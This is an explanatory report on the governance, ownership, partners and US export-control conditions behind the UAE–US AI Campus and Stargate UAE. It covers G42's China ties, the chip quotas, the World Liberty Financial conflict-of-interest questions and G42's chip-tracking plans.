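# Who builds and governs the UAE–US AI Campus and Stargate UAE

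## G42, its leaders and US chip controls before May 2025

The UAE–US AI Campus is a planned 5-gigawatt group of AI data centres in Abu Dhabi. Its first part, Stargate UAE, will have a capacity of 1 gigawatt. The Emirati company G42 is building Stargate UAE with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser, chairs G42, and Peng Xiao is its group chief executive.

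The presidents of the UAE and the United States unveiled the campus on 15 May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a 10-square-mile site, the largest of its kind outside the United States, that G42 builds and several US companies help to operate. Sixteen months earlier, the chairman of a US congressional committee had asked the Commerce Department to consider G42 for a trade blacklist.

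### Data centres, gigawatts and export law

An AI data centre houses thousands of specialised chips, joined by fast cables so they can work together on one AI model. Some train new models and others run finished ones for users. The chips' capacity for calculation is called compute.

Developers state the size of such a site in watts because electricity limits it. Chips change every year or two, while the power connection stays. Almost all the electricity turns into heat, which the operator has to remove. One gigawatt is a billion watts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. IT power is the part that reaches the computers, excluding cooling and other overheads. If a site draws 1 gigawatt and uses a fifth of it for overheads, its IT power is 800 megawatts.

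Power capacity gives only a rough estimate of the number of chips a site can run. A rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips draws about 130 kilowatts, or 1.8 kilowatts per chip, so a gigawatt of IT power can run about 550,000 of them. Analysts compare stocks of different chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (the company's leading AI chip of 2023) that would have the same computing capacity. A Blackwell chip counts as about two and a half H100s, though the ratio varies with the type of calculation.

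The Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces, apply to American goods anywhere in the world and to goods that a foreign factory makes with certain American technology, software or machinery. Nvidia designs its chips in California, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of them using American tools. A shipment of these chips from Taiwan to Abu Dhabi can therefore need a BIS licence even if it never enters the US, and so can a later resale from Abu Dhabi to somewhere else.

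Remote use of AI chips is harder to control. *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, a study from CSIS, a Washington think tank, by four scholars who visited the country in late 2024, points out that customers can access the chips remotely, so unauthorized users can get computing power even while the hardware stays secure. Diversion means passing on chips or their use to someone the exporter's government has not authorized. In the Gulf, the US government has mostly worried about diversion to China.

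### G42 and its owners

G42, formally Group 42 Holding, is a private holding company founded in 2018. Its businesses include cloud computing, health care, satellites and surveillance technology. G42 names four investors on its website: Mubadala, one of Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth funds; Silver Lake, an American private equity firm; Microsoft; and the family office of Ray Dalio, the American hedge fund founder. Mubadala took its stake in 2020 and transferred two technology companies to G42 as part of the deal. Silver Lake paid about $800 million for a minority stake in April 2021, and Microsoft invested in 2024.

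Lim (2024), in *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft’s investment*, calls Sheikh Tahnoun G42's controlling shareholder as well as its chairman, though G42 does not include him among the investors it advertises.

Two G42 subsidiaries matter for the campus. G42 formed Core42, its cloud-computing company, by merging three units in October 2023. Khazna, the data-centre developer, was one of the companies that Mubadala handed over, and at the time it had three data centres with a total of 40 megawatts of IT power. In 2021 G42 agreed to pool its data centres with those of the state telecoms company e&, which left G42 with 60% of Khazna and e& with 40%. CSIS noted that Khazna, the main developer of Microsoft's AI data centres in the UAE, was therefore part-owned by a company that was still signing agreements with Huawei, the Chinese equipment maker on a US blacklist. In February 2025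 e& announced that it would sell its share to G42, Silver Lake and MGX, Abu Dhabi's state-backed AI investment company.

G42's website lists Martin Edelman, a New York lawyer, as a board member. The Abu Dhabi Media Office names the full board in *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs G42 Board of Directors meeting*, its official account of the year-end meeting for 2025.

| Board member | Post |
|---|---|
| Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed (chairman) | National security adviser; deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi |
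| Khaldoon Al Mubarak | Chief executive of Mubadala |
| Jassem Al Zaabi | Chairman of Abu Dhabi's Department of Finance |
| Brad Smith | Vice chair and president of Microsoft |
| Egon Durban | Co-chief executive of Silver Lake |
| Martin Edelman | Partner at the law firm Paul Hastings; general counsel of G42 USA |
| Peng Xiao | Group chief executive of G42 |

Dalio sat with the board a year earlier, according to The Circuit's *G42 board plots AI strategy with Microsoft’s Smith at the table*, but he is not on the later list. American shareholders so have two of the seven seats, and people with senior posts in Abu Dhabi's government or its funds have three, including the chair.

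### Sheikh Tahnoun and Peng Xiao

Sheikh Tahnoun (also spelled Tahnoon) is a brother of the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed. He has been national security adviser since 2016 and a deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi since 2023. TIME's *Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al-Nahyan* puts the business empire he oversees at $1.5 trillion, including two sovereign wealth funds. He also chairs MGX, and a company linked to him bought 49% of the Trump family's cryptocurrency venture, World Liberty Financial. A foreign official told CSIS scholars that Tahnoun expects AI to do any human-level job soon and to revolutionize both the economy and national security.

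G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoun, also chairs the Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council, which develops Abu Dhabi's policies on AI research, infrastructure and investment. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, is a member, according to *Peng Xiao*, a profile by Cleveland Clinic Abu Dhabi, the hospital he chairs. Both men therefore sit on the body that makes policy for the AI infrastructure their company builds, including the campus.

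In the U.S. Department of Commerce's May 2025 release, the UAE commits to stringent measures against diversion, G42 is the builder, and Sheikh Tahnoun speaks as chairman of the council. Because he also chairs G42, the Emirati state's promise to watch over G42 is to a large extent his promise to watch over his own company. This helps Washington because the person giving the assurance has the power to carry it out. But it leaves no Emirati authority clearly independent of G42 that could check on it, so the checks have to come from American companies or the US government.

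Before moving to Abu Dhabi, Peng Xiao spent a decade at MicroStrategy, an American maker of business-analysis software, where he rose to chief technology officer and led product development. CSIS reports that he gave up his US citizenship for Emirati citizenship. Before G42, he held leadership posts at Pegasus, a subsidiary of the Emirati surveillance company DarkMatter, according to a letter from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2024). He was still running G42 in October 2026, when *UAE has opportunity to reinvent itself as exporter of intelligence* (Abigael, 2026) reported on his appearance at a Dubai conference.

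His largest decision at G42 has been to commit the company to American technology. In 2023 he announced that it would stop buying from Huawei, and in early 2024 he announced the sale of its Chinese holdings. He also redirected its investment to Western markets. Under him, G42 invested in Cerebras, a Californian rival to Nvidia, and placed orders with it. Cerebras's plans for a stock market listing then ran into US scrutiny of its Emirati backer. By December 2025 Cerebras no longer listed G42 as an investor, though G42 remained its biggest customer, as Semafor's *Abu Dhabi-based G42 taps out of Cerebras* (2025) reported.

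### Why Washington distrusted G42

Suspicion of G42 began with concerns about surveillance. In December 2019 The New York Times reported allegations that ToTok, a messaging app whose sole registered shareholder was G42, was used to spy on its users, and Apple and Google removed it from their stores. G42 also reportedly absorbed large parts of DarkMatter, which broke up after a 2019 scandal over the hacking of journalists and activists.

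China became the main issue in November 2023, when The New York Times reported on G42's links to the country. According to Fortune's summary of that reporting, US officials had warned G42 and Emirati intelligence officials that China might be using its relationship with the company to spy on the United States. They feared that China could obtain advanced AI technology and Americans' genetic data, which COVID tests made by G42's Chinese partner BGI might have collected. Huawei had supplied servers and other equipment for G42's data centres, and G42 owned about $100 million of shares in ByteDance, TikTok's parent company.

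On 3 January 2024 Mike Gallagher, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo asking her department to examine whether G42 and 13 subsidiaries and affiliates belonged on the Entity List. Exporters need a licence to ship controlled goods to the foreign bodies on this list, which BIS maintains. Gallagher alleged that Peng Xiao operated or was affiliated with a wide network of companies that supported China's military and human rights abuses. He argued that American hardware and software could pass from G42 to its Chinese affiliates, and that Huawei could evade the sanctions against it by using the computing services of a partner like G42.

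The letter's arguments are about risk and association, and they draw on company documents, press reports and research ties. It cites no case in which G42 passed a controlled American chip to China. BIS did not put G42 on the list, but the letter made it harder for G42 and the American partners named in it to do nothing.

### What G42 gave up

By then G42 had already begun to reduce its ties to China. In December 2023 Peng Xiao told the Financial Times that the company would phase out Huawei hardware. "We cannot work with both sides," he said. He attributed the decision to caution towards US partners, but also said that Chinese firms were not the leaders in AI. In February 2024 he told Bloomberg News that G42 had sold all its investments in China and no longer needed a physical presence there (*Abu Dhabi AI Firm G42 to Pare Back China Presence*, 2024). The company denied the New York Times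 report and said it had followed a strategy of full alignment with US partners since 2022.

That last claim is hard to reconcile with the history of G42's 42X Fund. G42 launched the $10 billion fund in 2022 with headquarters in Shanghai, according to EnterpriseAM's *G42’s China-focused fund is now run by Lunate*.

The evidence for the hardware is stronger than for the shares. G42 representatives told the CSIS scholars that the company had scrapped Chinese equipment worth $1.7–2 billion, though one of them admitted that much of the equipment had already lost a good part of its value. Microsoft officials said their staff had watched workers remove Huawei equipment. Microsoft had its own interest in the matter, but its account did come from outside G42.

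A G42 representative said the company had given up its stakes in ByteDance and two Chinese hardware makers, xFusion and Honor, in November 2023. In July 2024, Bloomberg reported that Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment firm, had taken over the 42X Fund, which still held shares in ByteDance and the online retailer JD.com. G42 no longer owned these stakes, but Sheikh Tahnoun, who controlled G42 and also oversees Lunate, kept his influence over them. CSIS saw another reason to doubt that G42 had cut its Chinese ties. China had retaliated when other countries removed its equipment, but it didn't publicly complain when G42 did so. The CSIS scholars speculated that this might be a sign of a quiet understanding between the Chinese and UAE governments.

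The transfer of the ByteDance shares to Lunate mattered because it suggested that a promise by G42 did not bind its chairman's other companies. The shares were passive and would not by themselves get Nvidia chips into China.

### Microsoft's investment

On 16 April 2024 Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42. Microsoft would take a minority stake, and Brad Smith would join G42's board. G42 would move its data platform and other key systems to Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and the deal included support for a $1 billion fund for developers in the region (Microsoft 2024). The two companies also signed an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement", which they drew up in close consultation with the American and Emirati governments, though neither government is a party to it. The agreement commits both companies to US and international rules on trade, security and responsible AI.

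Microsoft's investment in G42 required negotiation with the Biden administration, and G42 agreed to remove Huawei hardware as part of the deal, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft invests $1.5B in UAE-based AI company G42* (2024). Bloomberg reported that G42 had reached an understanding with the Commerce Department the year before to shrink its presence in China. Microsoft's agreement with G42 also gave it the right to audit how G42 used the technology, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. Two months later, Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, called the deal a "positive development" because it replaced Huawei with Microsoft.

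The US government left G42 off the blacklist and let Microsoft join the company's board and gain access to its data centres, an approach it would use again. This approach depends on how closely Microsoft wants to scrutinise a partner it also profits from. In July 2024, members of the House committee asked the administration to review G42's foreign ties before the deal went further. In late 2024, the government reportedly licensed a shipment of Nvidia H100s to the UAE for a data centre that Microsoft operated.

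CSIS reported that G42 wanted to build 10 to 100 times the data-centre capacity in its agreement with Microsoft, alone or with other partners. The CSIS scholars toured one G42 site and found no reason to dispute that its security matched normal American commercial practice. But they doubted whether normal commercial security, in the US or the UAE, would stop a determined foreign state. They advised supporting the Microsoft projects and being wary of endorsing the larger plan.

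### The rules in early 2025

US controls on AI chips began on 7 October 2022, when BIS restricted sales of the most advanced ones to China. In October 2023 it extended the licence requirement to several dozen more countries, including the UAE, partly to stop Chinese buyers from getting the chips through third countries. From then on, each large order for Abu Dhabi needed US government approval.

In its last days, the Biden administration tried to replace this case-by-case system with a worldwide one. It published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, on 15 January 2025. The House committee's leaders from both parties had supported the plan in their *Letter to Secretary Raimondo Calling For Redlines* (2025) and asked for strict limits on dealings with companies tied to the Chinese Communist Party.

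The rule sorted countries into three groups. The United States and 18 close allies could buy AI chips almost freely, while China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo could not buy them. Every other country, including the UAE, was capped at 790 million points for 2025 to 2027, measured in BIS's own unit of chip performance. An H100 scores about 15,800 points, so the cap was roughly 50,000 H100-equivalents. A government that signed a security agreement with Washington could double its country's cap. A company that met strict security standards could apply for a separate quota of up to about 320,000 H100-equivalents, and approved American cloud companies could place up to 7% of their worldwide AI compute in any one capped country.

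These limits were tight for G42's plans. If all the power went to Blackwell chips, the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE would support about 275,000 H100-equivalents, more than five times the basic ceiling for the whole country. The full gigawatt would support about 1.4 million, well above even the larger company quota.

Nvidia and several governments in the middle group objected to the rule, and the Trump administration agreed with them. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, BIS announced that it was withdrawing the rule. The bureau said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. It promised a replacement but gave no date. The withdrawal removed the ceiling but not the October 2023 licence requirement, so G42 still needed US approval for its chips when the two presidents met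 in Abu Dhabi on 15 May.

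## The May 2025 agreement and the companies in Stargate UAE

On 15 May 2025 the American and Emirati governments announced the campus and the US–UAE AI Acceleration Partnership, a framework for cooperation on chips, investment and security. On 22 May six companies announced a separate agreement to build Stargate UAE, a computing cluster that will make up the campus's first gigawatt.

### The government framework

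In its release, the U.S. Department of Commerce describes the campus as a base from which American cloud companies can serve the surrounding region. The finished 5-gigawatt site would include a science park and run on nuclear, solar and gas power. Barakah, the UAE's only nuclear plant, can produce 5.6 gigawatts, so the campus could use almost as much electricity as the plant generates.

According to the release, the compute is reserved for "US hyperscalers" (the largest American cloud companies) and other approved cloud providers. The release gives two accounts of who will run the site. The main text says G42 will build the campus and several US companies will help operate it, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's statement in the same release says American companies will operate the data centres and sell "American-managed cloud services throughout the region".

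The commercial case in the release is based on distance, as nearly half of humanity lives within 3,200 kilometres of the UAE. A signal in optical fibre takes about 30 milliseconds to travel that far and back, compared with roughly 125 milliseconds for a round trip between Virginia and India. The difference matters for live services such as voice calls, but much less for a chatbot that takes several seconds to write its answer, and not at all for training a new model.

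Neither government's release gives the number of chips. On 14 May, Reuters reported a preliminary agreement, later summarised in *American National Security for Sale*, a report by the Senate Banking Committee's Democratic minority. The agreement would allow the UAE 500,000 advanced chips a year over five years, including 100,000 a year for G42. *AI Arrives in the Middle East*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, gives the same split, with 20% for G42 and the rest for US companies.

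The reported chip numbers fit the announced power. Five years of deliveries would total 2.5 million chips, which would need about 4.5 gigawatts at 1.8 kilowatts per Blackwell chip.

### What each government obtained

The agreement could give the UAE far more computing power than the Biden administration had been willing to allow. If all the chips were Blackwells, a year's supply of 500,000 would have the computing power of about 1.25 million H100s, about 25 times the AI Diffusion Rule's basic three-year ceiling for the whole country. But the framework was only a political commitment, and the chips still needed US licences.

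In return, the UAE promised to "invest in, build, or finance" American data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE, according to *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025), a White House fact sheet. If G42 completes the campus, the UAE would have to support at least 5 gigawatts of data centres in the United States. Under this wording, a loan or a minority stake might count, and the fact sheet sets no deadline.

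The data-centre promise supports a larger pledge the UAE made in March 2025 to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. That is about $140 billion a year, or roughly a quarter of the UAE's annual economic output. The White House put total Emirati direct investment in the United States at $35 billion in 2023. That figure leaves out most of the shares and bonds that Emirati state funds hold, but the pledge is so large that it is safer to read it as a target than as a forecast.

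The UAE also agreed to bring its national security rules closer to American ones and to protect US technology from diversion. Neither release mentions China when it describes the AI agreement. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters article in The Straits Times, reports that the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's American data centres in return for Nvidia chips and other technology.

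G42 said it had already removed its Chinese hardware and sold its Chinese shares by early 2024, so part of this promise repeated an earlier claim. American suspicion persisted, however. Senate Banking Democrats cite an October 2025 Financial Times article reporting that, according to intelligence gathered under Biden, G42 had provided technology that China used to improve its missiles. The Democrats describe this as US technology, while the newspaper's headline refers to UAE technology. The difference matters because transferring purely Emirati technology might not have broken American export rules.

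### The six partners

SoftBank Group's *Global Tech Alliance Launches Stargate UAE* (2025), the companies' joint announcement, divides the work on the first gigawatt as follows.

| Company | Task in Stargate UAE |
|---|---|
| G42 | Builds the cluster |
| OpenAI | Operates it with Oracle |
| Oracle | Operates it with OpenAI |
| Nvidia | Supplies its Grace Blackwell GB300 systems |
| Cisco | Supplies networking and security |
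| SoftBank | Partner; the announcement gives it no specific task |

Within G42, the data-centre developer Khazna does the work, delivering what Middle East AI News' *Microsoft and G42 announce 200MW UAE data centre expansion* calls the project's "infrastructure layer".

The announcement doesn't specify how OpenAI and Oracle will divide the work of operating the cluster. At Stargate's first American site, in Abilene, Texas, Oracle runs the cloud service and OpenAI uses it, and the Abu Dhabi cluster may work the same way. Each Nvidia GB300 system is a rack that combines 72 Blackwell chips with ordinary processors. Cisco's contribution includes "zero-trust" security, in which the network checks every user and device at each request, even those already inside it. This is useful on a site where an Emirati company owns the buildings and American companies handle the models.

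SoftBank's role is the least clear. It partners with OpenAI and Oracle in the American Stargate venture, where it mainly raises money. Its chairman, Masayoshi Son, said only that SoftBank was "proud to support" the UAE's project, and the announcement mentions no SoftBank investment in Abu Dhabi.

The Emirati side also invests in OpenAI through MGX, so Sheikh Tahnoun chairs both the company that builds OpenAI's Abu Dhabi cluster and a fund that gains if OpenAI does well. This gives him a reason to treat OpenAI fairly as a tenant. It also gives OpenAI a reason to avoid quarrels with him, which could matter if OpenAI had to report a problem with G42 to Washington.

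### Who owns and uses the chips

The joint announcement names a builder, two operators and a chip supplier, but no owner of the chips. *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, by the research group Epoch AI (updated on 18 November 2026), lists G42 as the likely owner and OpenAI as the likely user.

If Epoch AI is right that G42 owns the chips, G42 pays for them and bears the risk that they lose value as newer ones appear, while OpenAI gets computing power without buying the hardware. G42 would also have a legal claim to the machines if the partnership broke down, but it would still need American suppliers for repairs and software, and US export rules would limit what it could do with the machines.

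Ownership also affects whose share of the chips in the reported agreement the cluster uses. Epoch AI estimates that the first 200 megawatts will hold the equivalent of 253,000 H100s, or about 100,000 Blackwell chips. That equals all of G42's reported allowance for one year. Over five years, the allowance would total 500,000 chips, close to the roughly 550,000 Blackwells that a full gigawatt can run.

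Epoch AI expects the full gigawatt in early 2028, but G42 could not fill it by then with 100,000 Blackwell chips a year. The partners could make up the difference if Oracle bought some of the chips, or if G42 used newer models that do more work per watt. Epoch AI allows for purchases by Oracle, since it reads the reported agreements as letting "G42 and/or Oracle" acquire 100,000 chips a year.

Stargate UAE will benefit others besides OpenAI. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, said in the joint announcement that it would let every Emirati government agency and commercial institution connect its data to the most advanced AI models. These customers would use the chips through OpenAI's or Oracle's services, without controlling the machines.

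### OpenAI for Countries

Stargate UAE was the first project of OpenAI for Countries, a programme in which OpenAI helps governments build what it calls "sovereign AI capability" in coordination with the US government. Sovereign AI usually means that a country runs AI on machines in its own territory and under its own laws. OpenAI wanted ten such partnerships in the programme's first phase. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes "dual investments", in which the partners build a cluster in the UAE and the UAE puts money into Stargate sites in the United States.

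This is a limited form of sovereignty. The data can stay in the country, but OpenAI supplies the models, Nvidia supplies the chips, and the US government must approve the chips. OpenAI describes the programme as rooted in democratic values, but the UAE is a federation of hereditary monarchies that bans political parties. Its selection as first partner suggests that money, electricity supply and relations with Washington mattered more than those values.

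OpenAI's announcement also promised that the UAE would be the first country to "enable ChatGPT nationwide", so that all its people could use the company's tools. News outlets soon reported that everyone in the UAE would get ChatGPT Plus, the $20-a-month subscription, for free. Khaleej Times (2025) looked for the origin of this claim and found no direct source, only the sentence in OpenAI's announcement. Emirates 24/7's *No Free ChatGPT Plus Subscriptions in the UAE* (2025) reported that the agreement did not include free individual subscriptions.

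It is unclear what the promise did include, because people in the UAE could already use both the free and paid versions of ChatGPT.

The clearest results so far are contracts with institutions. OpenAI signed four agreements in Abu Dhabi on 2 November 2026, according to *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026). Under one, OpenAI's models help officials check permit and certificate applications against government rules, starting with food imports. Officials still make the final decisions. Under another, Mubadala will use AI to find investments and assess their risks. Inception42, a G42 subsidiary, also signed a five-year agreement to bring OpenAI's models to Emirati government bodies, businesses and schools.

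The permit system runs on chips inside the UAE, but probably not on Stargate UAE's, because Epoch AI still estimated that cluster's working capacity at zero on 18 November.

### The other 4 gigawatts

Stargate UAE accounts for a fifth of the planned campus. G42 needs other American companies as tenants for the rest, since the framework reserves the compute for American companies and approved cloud providers.

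In September 2025 the news site Semafor reported that G42 was negotiating with Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, and that talks with Google had gone furthest. G42 also wanted chips from AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm, three of Nvidia's American competitors. The report relied on one person with direct knowledge of the talks. Kachwala writes in *Abu Dhabi-backed G42 aims to diversify chip suppliers for AI campus* that none of the companies confirmed the report to Reuters.

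A second chip supplier would give G42 some bargaining power over prices and protect it from shortages at Nvidia. The campus would still be just as dependent on the US government, because US export controls cover advanced chips from all four companies.

Of the possible tenants, Microsoft has since made the most definite commitment. In November 2025 it announced 200 megawatts of new capacity with G42, to be delivered by Khazna and expected to start opening before the end of 2026, according to Zawya's *Microsoft and G42 accelerate UAE's digital future with major data centre expansion*. Khazna builds in Abu Dhabi, Dubai and Ajman, so it is unclear whether any of this capacity is part of the campus.

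In July 2026 the Commerce Department eased its export rules for the UAE. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a CNBC report, lists eight American companies that would get streamlined treatment for some equipment in Emirati data centres. They are the five possible tenants from September 2025, plus Apple, OpenAI and Oracle. The rule makes it easier for these companies to install chips in the UAE but doesn't oblige them to rent space there.

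It is unclear whether Google or any of the other four has signed a lease on the campus. Since the Iran war, would-be tenants also have to wait for a new plan. The Straits Times reported in September 2026 that the UAE would probably spread all capacity after the first gigawatt over several sites.

### World Liberty Financial and MGX

While the UAE was seeking American chips, Emirati interests linked to Sheikh Tahnoun bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency business that belonged to Trump's family, for $500 million. Trump and his sons had launched the business in September 2024 with Steve Witkoff, whom Trump later made special envoy to the Middle East, and two of Witkoff's sons. The buyer, a company called Aryam Investment 1, agreed to the deal on 16 January 2025, four days before Trump's inauguration. The Wall Street Journal made the deal public on 31 January 2026.

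The Senate Banking Democrats make the most detailed version of the charge in an undated report that lists events up to February 2026. Relying mostly on press investigations, they state that Trump family entities received at least $187 million up front and the Witkoff family at least $31 million. After the purchase, G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, and its general counsel, Martin Edelman, joined World Liberty's board. Another G42 executive, Fiacc Larkin, became World Liberty's chief strategic adviser while keeping his job at G42. Leaders of G42, which wanted the chips, therefore had senior roles in a business partly owned by the president whose administration would decide whether G42 could have them.

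A second deal involved MGX. In May 2025, shortly before Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, World Liberty announced that MGX would use World Liberty's stablecoin, USD1, to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer promises to exchange for a dollar. The issuer holds dollars or government bonds to back the tokens and keeps the interest. Binance still held more than $2 billion of USD1 in July 2025. At an interest rate of 4%, the reserves backing those tokens would earn about $80 million a year, of which the Trump family could claim about $30 million, according to a Bloomberg calculation that the report cites.

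The Democrats then list ten decisions that helped the UAE, including the withdrawal of the AI Diffusion Rule, the preliminary chip agreement of May 2025, the November 2025 licence for G42's first 35,000 Blackwell chips, and Trump's pardon of Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao. They conclude that these decisions raise the "possibility" of a pay-to-play scheme, but do not claim to have proved one. Their report includes no replies from the White House, World Liberty or the UAE.

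In response to the charge, Trump confirmed in November 2026 that he co-owns World Liberty but said he knew nothing about its Emirati investors, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Confirms He Co-Owns Crypto Firm but Says 'I Know Nothing'* (2026). The article adds that his son Eric signed the 2025 deal. Trump also defended keeping his share of the business, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Defends Sons' Crypto Business* (2026). When the stake became public, a World Liberty spokesman said neither Trump nor Witkoff had taken part in the transaction.

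Trump's answer is more plausible for some decisions than for others. The sale of the stake was secret in May 2025, so he may not have known the buyer when he announced the campus. By then, however, World Liberty had announced MGX's use of USD1. The July 2026 export rule, in which the US government promised to "favorably review" chip applications involving MGX, came more than five months after newspapers named Sheikh Tahnoun as the investor. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, called the rule corrupt and said Trump's financial disclosure showed he had made $263 million from the World Liberty deal.

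The Commerce Department instead justified the rule by citing the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner and its support for the American war against Iran. CNBC found no evidence in the rule that the World Liberty dealings had influenced it, though a published regulation would be unlikely to contain such evidence.

Several of the ten decisions have explanations that do not depend on the UAE's money. The withdrawal of the AI Diffusion Rule benefited every capped country, not only the UAE. The government dropped its lawsuit against Binance while abandoning most of its other cryptocurrency cases. The chip approvals of November 2025 also covered Saudi Arabia, which had no reported stake in World Liberty, although the Trump family does business there too. The favourable treatment of MGX is harder to explain this way, because the rule specifically names the fund.

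The evidence shows a serious conflict of interest, whether or not the money changed any decision, but it doesn't prove that the UAE received chips because of the money. Proof would require messages or testimony connecting the chip negotiations with the World Liberty deal. Senate Democrats called for hearings on that question in July 2026. IBTimes UK's *Trump Family's $500 Million Crypto Deal Faces Fresh Questions* (2026) reported that the timing of the stake and the later chip approvals was still drawing scrutiny in late November.

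## US conditions on the chips, May 2025 to December 2026

In May 2025 the UAE promised to prevent diversion, and the two governments reserved the campus's compute for American and other approved cloud providers. The U.S. Department of Commerce also announced stronger "Know-Your-Customer" checks, in which a cloud provider identifies a customer and its owners before renting out compute. The announcement didn't specify what a customer would have to prove, who would approve a provider or what the penalty for a breach would be. Over the next 18 months the US government settled some of these terms through licences and two export rules, and G42 offered to allow American monitoring of its machines.

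### The quota and the first licences

*US close to letting UAE import millions of Nvidia AI chips* (Freifeld, Reuters, May 2025) describes a draft import quota of 500,000 advanced chips a year, with a fifth for G42. Under the draft, the quota would run at least until 2027 and possibly until 2030. A working group would later settle the security requirements and define "advanced chip". The definition matters because a quota counted in chips allows more computing power each time Nvidia releases a faster model. One of the article's two sources said opposition to the deal was growing inside the US government.

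G42's share over the life of the deal could reach 1 million to 1.5 million H100-equivalents, according to Fortune's *US mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (2025). If one Blackwell chip equals 2.5 H100s, G42 would need four to six years of its reported allowance to reach that total. The estimate therefore fits an agreement that runs to 2030 better than one that ends in 2027, unless G42 bought newer chips.

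The first approvals came in October 2025, after the UAE agreed to reciprocal investments in the United States. The US government cleared chip exports to the UAE for American companies such as Oracle, but not for G42. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* describes G42's exclusion as a setback for the UAE's plans to own AI infrastructure and export its products. G42's security measures had helped it win some licences under Biden, and it now had to make the same security case to a new administration.

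The U.S. Department of Commerce authorised chip sales to G42 and the Saudi company Humain on 19 November 2025, according to *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025). The department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* allowed each company to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips (GB300s), on condition that it met "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would monitor compliance. The statement doesn't list the requirements, which BIS was still discussing with the companies.

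At 1.8 kilowatts per chip, 35,000 Blackwells need about 63 megawatts, less than a third of the 200 megawatts in Stargate UAE's first stage. If the department was counting GB300 modules, which hold two Blackwell chips each, they would need 126 megawatts, still too little to fill the stage. Yet Peng Xiao said in January 2026 that the first deliveries would bring the whole stage online, TNW reported. G42 would need further approvals to fill the stage alone, or Oracle could supply some of the machines under its own licence.

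The approvals also gave the US government a useful regulatory precedent, according to the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026). The department had now licensed a large order for an Emirati company in its own right, after approving only American buyers a month earlier.

### Monitoring inside G42's data centres

G42 keeps controlled American chips in what it calls its Regulated Technology Environment. In a November 2025 press release, AAP's *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*, the company said this system would govern the newly licensed chips. G42 screens the staff who work there, restricts physical and network access, logs activity, and separates the regulated machines from its other machines. It says the controls follow principles from NIST SP 800-53, the US government's standard catalogue of security measures.

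In February 2026 G42 announced plans to add a "common operating picture", a continuously updated record of where each American AI chip is, who controls it and whether its use is authorised. It also planned to track computing cryptographically, down to the individual token (a fragment of text that a language model reads or writes). An inspector can tell if someone has altered a cryptographic record.

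The location record could expose a stolen rack. G42 hasn't said how it would verify location, but one known method is to time a chip's reply to a trusted server. A signal takes about 60 milliseconds to travel through fibre from Abu Dhabi to Shenzhen and back, so a chip that answers an Abu Dhabi server in 2 milliseconds can't be in China. The activity logs could expose an unauthorised account, and the token counts could reveal a customer using far more compute than its contract allows. None of these records would easily expose an authorised customer secretly working for someone else.

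It is less clear who would see the data. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, told a House committee that the system could give American policymakers "total transparency" about G42's clusters (Combs, 2026, *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*). G42 promised only "structured engagement channels" with the relevant authorities. That could mean a live feed to BIS or a report that G42 writes every few months. The difference matters because no Emirati authority that might check such a report is clearly independent of G42's chairman.

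Accounts also differ on how much of the system exists. TNW wrote that G42 had built the monitoring by February, and the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* describes the tracking of every token and workload in the present tense. But the State Department's statement on a meeting of 26 March, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026), calls the Regulated Technology Environment "already operational" and says that G42 and its American partners "are exploring" the common operating picture. The State Department had little reason to understate the progress of a project it supported, so in spring 2026 the ordinary security controls probably existed and the common operating picture probably did not.

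Helberg called the framework voluntary and said it could serve as a model for other countries in Pax Silica, a US-led partnership on AI supply chains. If it is voluntary, G42 could abandon it without breaking the law, unless BIS has made its terms conditions of a licence.

### The July 2026 rule

On 10 July 2026, BIS replaced case-by-case licensing for the main companies on the campus with a list of approved recipients (*Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, Federal Register).

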